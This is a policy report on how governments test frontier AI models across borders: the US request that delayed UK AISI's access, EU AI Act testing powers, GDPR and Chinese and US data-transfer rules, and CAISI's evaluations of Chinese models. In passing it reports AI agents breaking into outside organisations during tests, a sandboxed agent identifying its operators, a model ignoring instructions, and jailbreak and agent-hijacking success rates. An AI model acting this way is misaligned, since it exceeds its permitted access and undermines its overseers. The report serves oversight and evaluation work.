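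The evidence that AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1 does not rest on anonymous sources. Anthropic's announcement stated that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to widen access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access. As of 9 September, Anthropic had not explained the decision or linked it to AISI's July findings, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). The company's mention of the government suggests that Washington had some say in the decision, but does not prove that officials asked Anthropic to exclude AISI.

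OpenAI acted differently when it released GPT-6 Astra that same week, on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document dated the same day, has two sections on AISI's tests, so AISI must have had access to the model before its release. One section covers alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers intend. The other covers monitorability, meaning how easily a supervisor can detect bad behaviour from what the model writes and does.

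### The White House request and its reversal

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

The evidence for the request is good but comes mostly from anonymous sources. Politico relied on people familiar with the matter and on an unnamed senior official, who defended the policy. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that an unnamed British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Politico got no comment from Anthropic, Bloomberg got none from OpenAI, and neither outlet had a reply from the White House. Politico's statement that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request is unconfirmed but consistent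 with how the company handled Mythos 5.1.

The senior official told Politico that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra may conflict with that claim. There is no conflict if US agencies had finished with the model before AISI began. If they had not, either officials had not been applying the policy consistently or OpenAI had not been following it.

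It's also unclear which models the request covered. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects it with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. If the request covered those models, AISI could still query the public versions like any other customer, but it would have lost the chance to report flaws before release, and probably also access to the versions without safeguards. AISI continued its work on earlier models, and on 28 September it published an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra, by then on general release, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

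The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to a Reuters story carried by the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A named British official confirmed the reversal a day later. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said that Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

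Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. But for Anthropic's models it had started by 1 September, so it probably lasted closer to six weeks.

AISI almost certainly tested at least one of the November flagships, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, before its release. OpenAI released the model on 17 November with a system card that included AISI's findings, and Mowshowitz's review of the card has a section on misaligned behaviour that AISI found. The Zero Energy results, which AISI published on 1 December, are weaker evidence of early access because their abstract does not give the dates of the tests. This evidence does not show whether Anthropic gave AISI early access to its own November flagship, Claude Fable 5.2.

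### Who should test first

The American case is about security. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them, and each extra group with early access makes a leak more likely. Testers may also have the login to a version without safeguards, which would be worse to lose than the login to a commercial product. The companies are also American, as the senior official emphasised, and the US government can reasonably expect to learn about a dangerous model before its allies do.

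AISI's accident in July somewhat supports this argument. But a delay makes US systems safer only if American agencies use the time to find and fix flaws. British testers who query a model on American servers don't get its weights, and their findings could help the Americans fix those flaws.

Britain has made the case for independent testing since it founded the institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's original plan, argued that governments could not make effective policy without understanding the technology better. In October 2024 AISI added that state evaluators are uniquely able to use national security information in their tests. An American agency would have little reason to design a test around a weakness in a British power station, and Britain might not want to tell the agency about it.

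The case for testing models before release is also strong. SecureBio's discovery led to a change in GPT-6.2 Astra before the public could use it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release evaluations with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. A warning to British organisations is also more useful if it arrives before attackers have the model.

These positions are easier to reconcile than they may seem, because Britain needs early access but does not need to be first. The difficulty is fitting both countries' tests in before release. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before release, and the executive order of June 2026 lets developers show a model to US agencies for up to 30 days before release. If "US first" had meant giving US agencies all 22 days to themselves, AISI would not have started testing until the day of release.

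Testing at the same time would avoid this. The British and American institutes did so in 2024, when they jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment. US agencies could also start a few days earlier, which would give them time to deal with the most urgent flaws and still leave AISI a useful period before release.

### A request instead of a law

The accounts of the September request do not mention a data law, an export licence or a court order. A test on a simulated network need not contain personal data, so a localization rule would have had little to apply to. Nearly three months earlier, the Commerce Department had withdrawn its export order, which treated access to a running model as an export, a contested theory. AISI lost its early access because the White House asked for this and at least one company apparently agreed.

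Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that changing this would take legislation. The British and American institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 that covered joint testing and sharing access to models, but it did not guarantee AISI access.

OpenAI and Anthropic were formally free to refuse the White House. But Commerce had reserved the option to reimpose export controls on Anthropic if the company broke its commitments, which included cooperating with the government on protocols for future models. Anthropic therefore had good reason to treat a request as an instruction. This makes the case hard to classify as either a legal barrier or a lack of will by the developer. Informal government pressure was enough, and better testing technology would not have helped.

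Informal pressure is easier to remove than a statute. Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, according to the Telegraph, and it came within weeks. The pressure would also be easier to restore, because the White House would not need a vote in Congress or even a published order. Britain has so far kept to the voluntary approach. On the day Narayan confirmed the reversal, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stated that the institute was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

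### Securing the test environment

Because AISI depends on goodwill, it has to show that it can handle a dangerous model safely. It had found weaknesses in its own defences even before the July incident. In April it described putting OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation running it and one of the human operators, and worked out when some of the institute's research had taken place.

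After the July incident AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, sets out three changes that the institute had promised to make before restarting them:

- tighter controls on internet access;
- monitoring of evaluations in real time, as they run;
- a reassessment of how it designs both the tests and the environments in which they run.

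AISI made the changes with support from the NCSC and described them as the first phase of the work. It could then resume most of its evaluations. The pause overlapped with the White House request, so for most of September AISI could not have run its riskiest cyber tests on a new model even if a developer had offered one.

Tighter internet controls could lead evaluators to underestimate how dangerous a model is. AISI had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and a model may do worse without it. Copies of useful websites and code libraries inside the sandbox might restore some realism, but they take work to build and may leave out something that a capable model would have used.

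Monitoring seems easier to justify because it lets staff stop a run before an agent does serious harm, and the records could help a developer check how testers used its model. A developer may still want more than AISI's own description of these measures, and could reasonably ask for an outside inspection of the sandbox before giving testers in another country access to a model without safeguards.

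## The EU's power to test foreign models and its limits on data transfer

Britain's institute can test an American model before release only if the developer agrees. The European Commission's enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. These powers let it order any developer that offers a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) in the EU to open the model for testing, and fine the developer for refusing. By early December, the Commission had announced no such order. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits what data European organisations may send to evaluators abroad.

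### What the Commission can order

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, the power to test them. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented. If the information it has already requested is insufficient, it may then evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act. It may also investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

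The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission's online text marks the package's changes and shows none in Article 92.

Article 92 mentions access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, is much more specific. The Commission may ask for:

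- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it;
- any level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

The Commission may set a deadline and a minimum speed for the connection, and the developer must not impose limits that would seriously hamper the test. It may also require the developer to switch off any logging that could record what the testers do. This would help keep test questions secret, although the Commission would still need a way to check that the logging was off.

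On paper, this is far more than AISI gets. However, the order binds the company and gives European officials no authority over a data centre in Virginia. If the developer refuses, the Commission has to rely on penalties. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

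It is less clear whether the Commission can test a model before release. Stan reports that it can, but Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A developer could cite that exemption to keep the Commission from testing an unreleased model.

### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first enforcement case concerns this exemption. During tests in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

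*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked how many incidents had occurred and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. Three civil society groups have urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

In early December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment despite the research exemption, but legal experts have questioned this. An evaluation could come sooner than a fine, because the implementing regulation lets the Commission use its investigative powers before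 it opens proceedings.

Staffing may limit what the Commission attempts. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* puts the AI Office's enforcement team at 36 people when the powers took effect. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice had recommended a safety unit of 100.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to developers of the most advanced models. They commit to having independent external evaluators test a model before it goes on the EU market. A developer can skip this step if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed, or if it searched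 early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified.

The evaluators should get adequate access, which may include activations, gradients and a version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. The code therefore relies on the developer's promise to protect test questions, whereas an enclave would protect them technically. After release, the developer must also give evaluators free access to the most capable version and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The developer can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

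The chapter's rules on evaluators' qualifications cover expertise, information security and confidentiality, but not nationality or location. An American developer can therefore meet this commitment by using an American evaluator, without sending anything across a border.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that signed the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other large Chinese developers are not on the list. Companies that did not sign must still obey the Act and any order issued under Article 92.

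### When an EU order meets a US ban

The US Commerce Department can bar foreign persons from using an American developer's model, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. If the Commission orders the developer to let the Commission's experts test such a model, the developer can't obey both orders unless Commerce grants a licence.

The Commission could fine the company, and the maximum for one with yearly sales of €40 billion, for example, would be €1.2 billion. If the case were urgent and the Commission had preliminary evidence of an infringement, it could also keep the model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings. The US government could prosecute under the Export Control Reform Act, which punishes wilful violations with a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The company's executives, staff and servers are mostly within reach of American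 courts.

The developer would almost certainly obey the US government, as Anthropic did in June, because an executive is unlikely to risk prison to avoid a corporate fine. The company would probably apply for a licence and ask the Commission for more time, which the implementing regulation allows if the request gives reasons and arrives before the deadline. It could also argue that it was not to blame, since the Act punishes intentional or negligent conduct and requires proportionate fines. No EU court has ruled on that argument under the AI Act. The EU's "blocking statute", which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws, covers US sanctions on Cuba and Iran but not US export controls.

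A complete US ban on foreign use of a model would remove much of the conflict, because the developer couldn't offer the model in Europe and the Commission's power mainly concerns models on the EU market. A narrower ban would cause more trouble. The Commerce Department might let Europeans buy the public version but forbid foreign access to the weights, or to the version without safeguards. The Commission could then threaten the developer's European sales, even though the developer could not lawfully provide the access the Commission wanted.

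The Commission could get around this by appointing American experts, who would not need a licence if the US order covered only access. But it has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI developer in the previous 12 months, and many American evaluators work for developers. The scientific panel would be a poor source of such experts, because most of its members are likely to be foreign persons under US law. It has up to 60 members, with at least one from each EU country, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

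In the closest real case, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Thirty members of the European Parliament called for this in May. In June Anthropic offered access, and talks turned to how the European side would secure it, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The US export order took effect that month. The Commission had already said that once its powers began in August, it would make sure it got access "if needed", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

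ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model. ENISA got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. Both arrangements appear to have been voluntary. The prospect of an order to provide access may have helped ENISA get Mythos, but the Commission has not said so. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which configuration ENISA received. As The Next Web points out, the US government increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade issue, which gives the Commission another reason to prefer negotiation.

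### Sending test data out of the EU

The GDPR protects personal data, meaning information about people who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Real users' conversations often contain personal data, but test questions that evaluators invent seldom do, so they can usually be sent to any country. An organisation bound by the GDPR makes a "transfer" when it sends personal data to another organisation outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), or lets that organisation view the data from there. Chapter V of the regulation allows transfers by three main routes.

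The easiest legal route for transferring personal data out of the EU is an adequacy decision, in which the Commission finds that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Britain, Japan and South Korea have one, but China does not. The United States has a partial one, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework of July 2023, which covers only organisations that certify that they follow its rules. Only organisations under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Transportation can certify. This generally excludes non-profits, as well as all government bodies, such as CAISI, the American model-testing centre.

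Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework, and the court refused on 3 September 2025. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which had struck down the framework's two predecessors in 2015 and 2020. A careful sender therefore checks that the framework is still in force on the day of the transfer and has another lawful way to send the data.

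That other route is usually standard contractual clauses, which are terms written by the Commission that commit the recipient to protecting the data. The sender must also assess whether the recipient's government could override those commitments. This is hard for transfers to China, as TikTok's case shows. In May 2025 the Irish data regulator fined the company €530 million, mostly because it had let staff in China view European users' data remotely without showing that the data had protection there equivalent to the EU's. TikTok appealed the decision.

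The remaining route is through the exceptions in Article 49, such as explicit consent or important reasons of public interest. Regulators interpret these narrowly. The public interest must be one that EU or national law recognises, and a general wish to make AI safer may not qualify.

The Commission's own tests face very similar transfer limits, which a separate regulation imposes on EU institutions. If the AI Office used real Europeans' conversations to test a model on an American server, it would need a lawful way to transfer the prompts, even if it had ordered the developer to switch off logging.

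### When coded data count as personal

Senders often pseudonymise data, replacing names with codes and keeping the key that links the two. The Court of Justice ruled on such data in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It sent coded comments to the consultancy Deloitte and kept the key. The court held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned.

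However, the court held that the agency had to judge its duty to inform people from its own point of view, at the time it collected the comments. The data were personal for the agency, so it should have told people about the recipient, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The court did not decide which point of view applies to transfers abroad. A sender that keeps the key would be safer to assume that Chapter V applies.

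### An audit of 10,000 conversations

A chatbot company in Dublin might want an evaluator abroad to review 10,000 transcripts from European users and check how its model answered those who mentioned self-harm. Many of the transcripts would contain health information, and the GDPR requires an additional legal ground for processing it, wherever the evaluator is.

The company replaces account names with codes, but people also identify themselves in what they write. If 800 transcripts contain a full name, a workplace or a similar detail, and software removes 95% of these details, about 40 transcripts would still identify someone. The company wouldn't know which 40, so it would have to treat the whole set as personal data. Checking all 10,000 by hand, at two minutes each, would take one person about eight weeks.

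A random sample of 1,000 would take less than a week to check. If 5% of the model's answers were unsafe, the sample would normally estimate that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the full set. But the sample could easily miss rare failures. If one answer in 5,000 were dangerous, the sample would have only an 18% chance of containing an example, compared with 86% for the full set. The company might therefore send the checked sample to measure common failures and still need a transfer route for the rest.

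| Evaluator | Most likely route for the full set | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Adequacy decision for Britain | Few, beyond the GDPR's ordinary duties |
| Certified American company | Data Privacy Framework | The Court of Justice could annul the framework |
| American non-profit | Standard clauses | The company must assess US surveillance law |
| CAISI | Standard clauses | A US agency may not accept a contract under EU law |
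| Chinese evaluator | Standard clauses | The company would struggle to show equivalent protection |

The company could also invite the evaluator's staff to Dublin to read the transcripts on the company's machines. This would probably avoid a transfer if they took home only totals and examples that identified nobody. Logging in from their home country to view the transcripts would count as a transfer.

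## What the United States and China can test of each other's models

The US government regularly tests Chinese models, mostly by downloading their weights and running them on American computers. Chinese evaluators can't do the same with the strongest American models, because the weights aren't public. Both countries also restrict the data that an evaluator might want to send or collect. China relies mainly on three laws passed between 2016 and 2021, and the United States on a Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025. These restrictions matter a great deal for tests that use real people's records or conversations, but much less for tests that put invented questions to a downloaded model.

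### China's rules on sending data abroad

China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of "critical information infrastructure", such as power grids, banks and telecoms networks, to store the personal information and "important data" they collect in China inside the country. The Personal Information Protection Law places the same duty on any company that handles more personal information than a limit set by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Companies covered by either rule can still send the data abroad, but they must normally pass a CAC security assessment first.

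Important data are data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked, altered or destroyed. Companies found it hard to tell whether this broad definition covered their data. CAC eased this problem in March 2024 with its Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows. A company now needs an assessment on this ground only if a regulator has told it that its data are important or has publicly listed them as important.

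For personal information, the requirement depends on how many people's data the company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year. The table applies to companies that don't run critical infrastructure.

| Sent abroad since 1 January | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000 people's data, none of it sensitive | None of the three procedures below |
| 100,000 to just under 1 million people's data, none of it sensitive | A standard contract filed with CAC, or certification |
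| Fewer than 10,000 people's sensitive data | A standard contract filed with CAC, or certification |
| 1 million or more people's data, or 10,000 or more people's sensitive data | A CAC security assessment |

Health information counts as sensitive. If a foreign evaluator asked a Chinese chatbot company for 12,000 users' conversations about depression, the company would need a security assessment. A standard contract would be enough for 8,000 users, but only if the company had exported sensitive data on fewer than 2,000 other people that year. A large company with foreign offices or suppliers may already have exported too much to qualify.

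Most safety tests use invented questions, so these thresholds don't affect them, but cyber tests can face a different restriction. Chinese rules in force since September 2021 forbid anyone to share unpublished software vulnerabilities with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier. If a model found a new vulnerability in real software during a test in China, the testers could not simply include it in the transcript they sent to a foreign partner.

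Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. The Personal Information Protection Law contains a similar ban. Both bans apply to any amount of data, and the Data Security Law's covers data of any kind. An institute such as Britain's AISI, which has no enforcement powers, probably falls outside both bans. The European Commission is a harder case because it can fine developers under the AI Act. If it ordered a Chinese developer to hand over test logs stored in China, the developer would be wise to seek official approval first. CAISI, the American testing centre, has no enforcement powers either, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls.

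Two changes took effect on 1 January 2026, but neither altered the thresholds in the table. An amended Cybersecurity Law raised the maximum fines and added a provision on AI that calls for risk monitoring and safety supervision. New certification measures gave companies a more practical alternative to the standard contract.

### How China tests its own services

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment before launch if a service offered to the public could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, most chatbots need one. The measures don't apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

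A technical document from February 2024 set out how the assessment works, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks and draws at least 1,000 of them at random. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer. The 5% limit stops a developer from passing by making the model refuse everything. The company files its report, test questions and list of blocked keywords with CAC's local office, and officials can then try the service themselves.

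Most of the 31 risks concern a model's output, including political content, discrimination and false information. Passing is therefore little evidence of whether the model could attack a computer network or deceive its supervisors. Foreign evaluators concerned about cyberattacks or deception have to run their own tests, even if a Chinese company shares its whole filing.

### The US rule on bulk sensitive data

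The Justice Department's rule, 28 C.F.R. Part 202, limits transactions that could give "countries of concern" access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. These countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule also defines "covered persons", who include companies based in or at least half owned by those countries, their foreign employees, and foreign individuals who live mainly in those countries. A Chinese researcher living in California is usually not a covered person, but under the June 2026 export order she would have needed a licence to use Anthropic's models unless she had permanent residency.

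The rule applies when the data pass a threshold within 12 months.

| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | More than 100 people |
| Other "omic" data, such as large-scale measurements of a person's proteins | More than 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | More than 1,000 people |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health data | More than 10,000 people |
| Financial data | More than 10,000 people |
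| Linked personal identifiers, such as a name with a device number | More than 100,000 people |

If a dataset combines several types, the lowest threshold applies. Data still count toward the threshold if they are encrypted or have had names removed. This is stricter than the European approach, in which coded data might not count as personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone.

Above the threshold, a US organisation may not sell the data to a covered person, license access to them or make a similar commercial deal. It may hire a covered person as a supplier or employee if it follows government security requirements designed to keep that person from accessing the raw data, but not if the data are genomic or other omic data. An American company that sells data covered by the rule to an organisation in a third country, such as a British evaluator, must forbid resale to a country of concern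 or a covered person in the contract.

Exemptions include official US government business, some clinical trials and applications for drug approval. The exemption for government business covers work that contractors and grantees do for the government, so CAISI could probably arrange to exchange medical test data with a Chinese institution, which a private American evaluator could not do.

Models can fall under the rule if they contain personal data. In one of its examples, an American company trains an algorithm on bulk personal data and a Chinese-owned firm licenses the algorithm in order to extract the data, which the rule treats as illegal evasion. An evaluator in China who wanted the weights of a model trained on American patients' records would have to show a different purpose.

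### A shared genomic test set

A hospital in Boston and another in Beijing might want to test a model that predicts disease from a patient's genome. Each has 1,000 suitable patients, and they plan to pool the data so that both can run the same test.

The Boston hospital's data are ten times over the US threshold, so it cannot sell or license them to the Beijing hospital. Giving them away might be lawful, because the ban applies to commercial transactions and the Justice Department says it does not restrict research partnerships without payment or other consideration. But if the Beijing hospital provided its own data in return, those data could count as consideration, so a swap is riskier than a gift. The Boston hospital also cannot substitute data from the controlled-access repositories of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Since April 2025 the agency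 has barred institutions in countries of concern from using those repositories.

China's rules on human genetic resources require the Beijing hospital to report to the authorities before it shares genetic information with a foreign organisation. A security review also applies if the data include the genomes of more than 500 people.

The hospitals could shrink the test set to 100 American and 500 Chinese patients. If the model were wrong about 10% of the American patients, the margin of error on that estimate would be about 6 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the full 1,000. An ethnic group making up 5% of the American sample would have five members, too few to show whether the model works worse for them. The allowance also covers 12 months, so a second test with new patients might have to wait a year.

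Ordinary health records are easier to share. A thousand patients' records are well below the American threshold of 10,000, and in China a standard contract would probably be enough. If the model has open weights, neither hospital has to send records, because each can run its own copy and share only the scores.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has used open weights in much the same way to test Chinese models' hacking ability, software skills and safeguards. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration instructed CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models, and CAISI published its first results on 30 September. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

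The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's strongest, on almost every benchmark. The largest gaps were in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker feeds an AI agent instructions that divert it from the user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those running on leading American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

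These results were presented politically. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. CAISI reported how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, but gave no equivalent figure for American government narratives. Its finding that DeepSeek cost more to use was also fragile, because it relied on a comparison with one American model, which was 35% cheaper on average for similar performance. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro the following spring, it was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

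None of this makes the capability results wrong, and CAISI's later reports explain its methods in more detail. For the V4 Pro evaluation, published on 1 May 2026, CAISI ran the model on cloud chips and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on a science benchmark. It chose the nine benchmarks before it saw the results. It then combined the scores using item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

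p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 14 times as high. It should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

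CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. Contaminated public benchmarks may explain part of the difference. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of moving software from one programming language to another, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. But V4 Pro also trailed on a public set of hacking challenges, scoring 32% to GPT-5.5's 71%, so contamination probably doesn't explain all of it. DeepSeek may also have chosen to report benchmarks that favored its model.

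In July CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the clearest account of how the centre runs Chinese models. CAISI downloaded the weights of Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without querying either developer's API. It did not specify in its 2025 announcement how it ran the first three DeepSeek models.

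| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (writing attacks on a browser component) | 21% | 38% | 41% | 57% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking challenges) | 39% | 48% | 71% | 66% |
| PortBench (private software test) | 42% | 61% | 78% | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91% | 91% | 96% | 93% |

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about equal in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Britain's AISI similarly put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, and found that the gap had narrowed since 2025. This agreement is good evidence that CAISI's cyber results do not simply reflect American politics, although the two institutes work closely together.

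The safeguards comparison is weaker because CAISI tested the American models with all the filters that the public versions have, but tested GLM-5.2 with no filters around it. This setup fairly tests what happens when someone runs GLM-5.2 on their own machines, but it doesn't allow a fair comparison of Z.ai's online service with ChatGPT. CAISI warns that tests of the developers' APIs could give different results. For the capability tests, CAISI switched off the American models' outer filters, so an ordinary user might get less help from them than the table shows.

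CAISI may also have underestimated what a determined attacker could get from GLM-5.2. Anyone with a model's weights can alter them to remove its tendency to refuse, but CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals in place. This probably had little effect on the exploit-writing results, since the model refused none of the ten tasks in that test. It could matter more in biology, where the model refused some questions.

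### Four tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company wanted time to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, and GLM-5.3 was still the latest Chinese model on NIST's list of the centre's work in early December. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent agency.)

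Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and gains from this contrast, so outside confirmation is valuable.

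Some test results, at least on GLM-5.3's abilities, came out in October. The security company Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation, which rated the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

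Four organisations published tests of a Chinese model within about nine weeks of the release of its weights, without needing Z.ai's permission. A reader who distrusts CAISI or Anthropic can compare their findings with the others' or download the model and repeat the tests. Only a small group could do this with a closed American model.

Independent checks may become more important if the White House takes closer control of CAISI. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites a report in The Information. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

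### What a downloaded model leaves out

An evaluator who downloads a model doesn't need to send anything abroad, so China's data laws hardly apply unless the model contains personal information or important data. The US bulk data rule doesn't apply, because no American data go to China.

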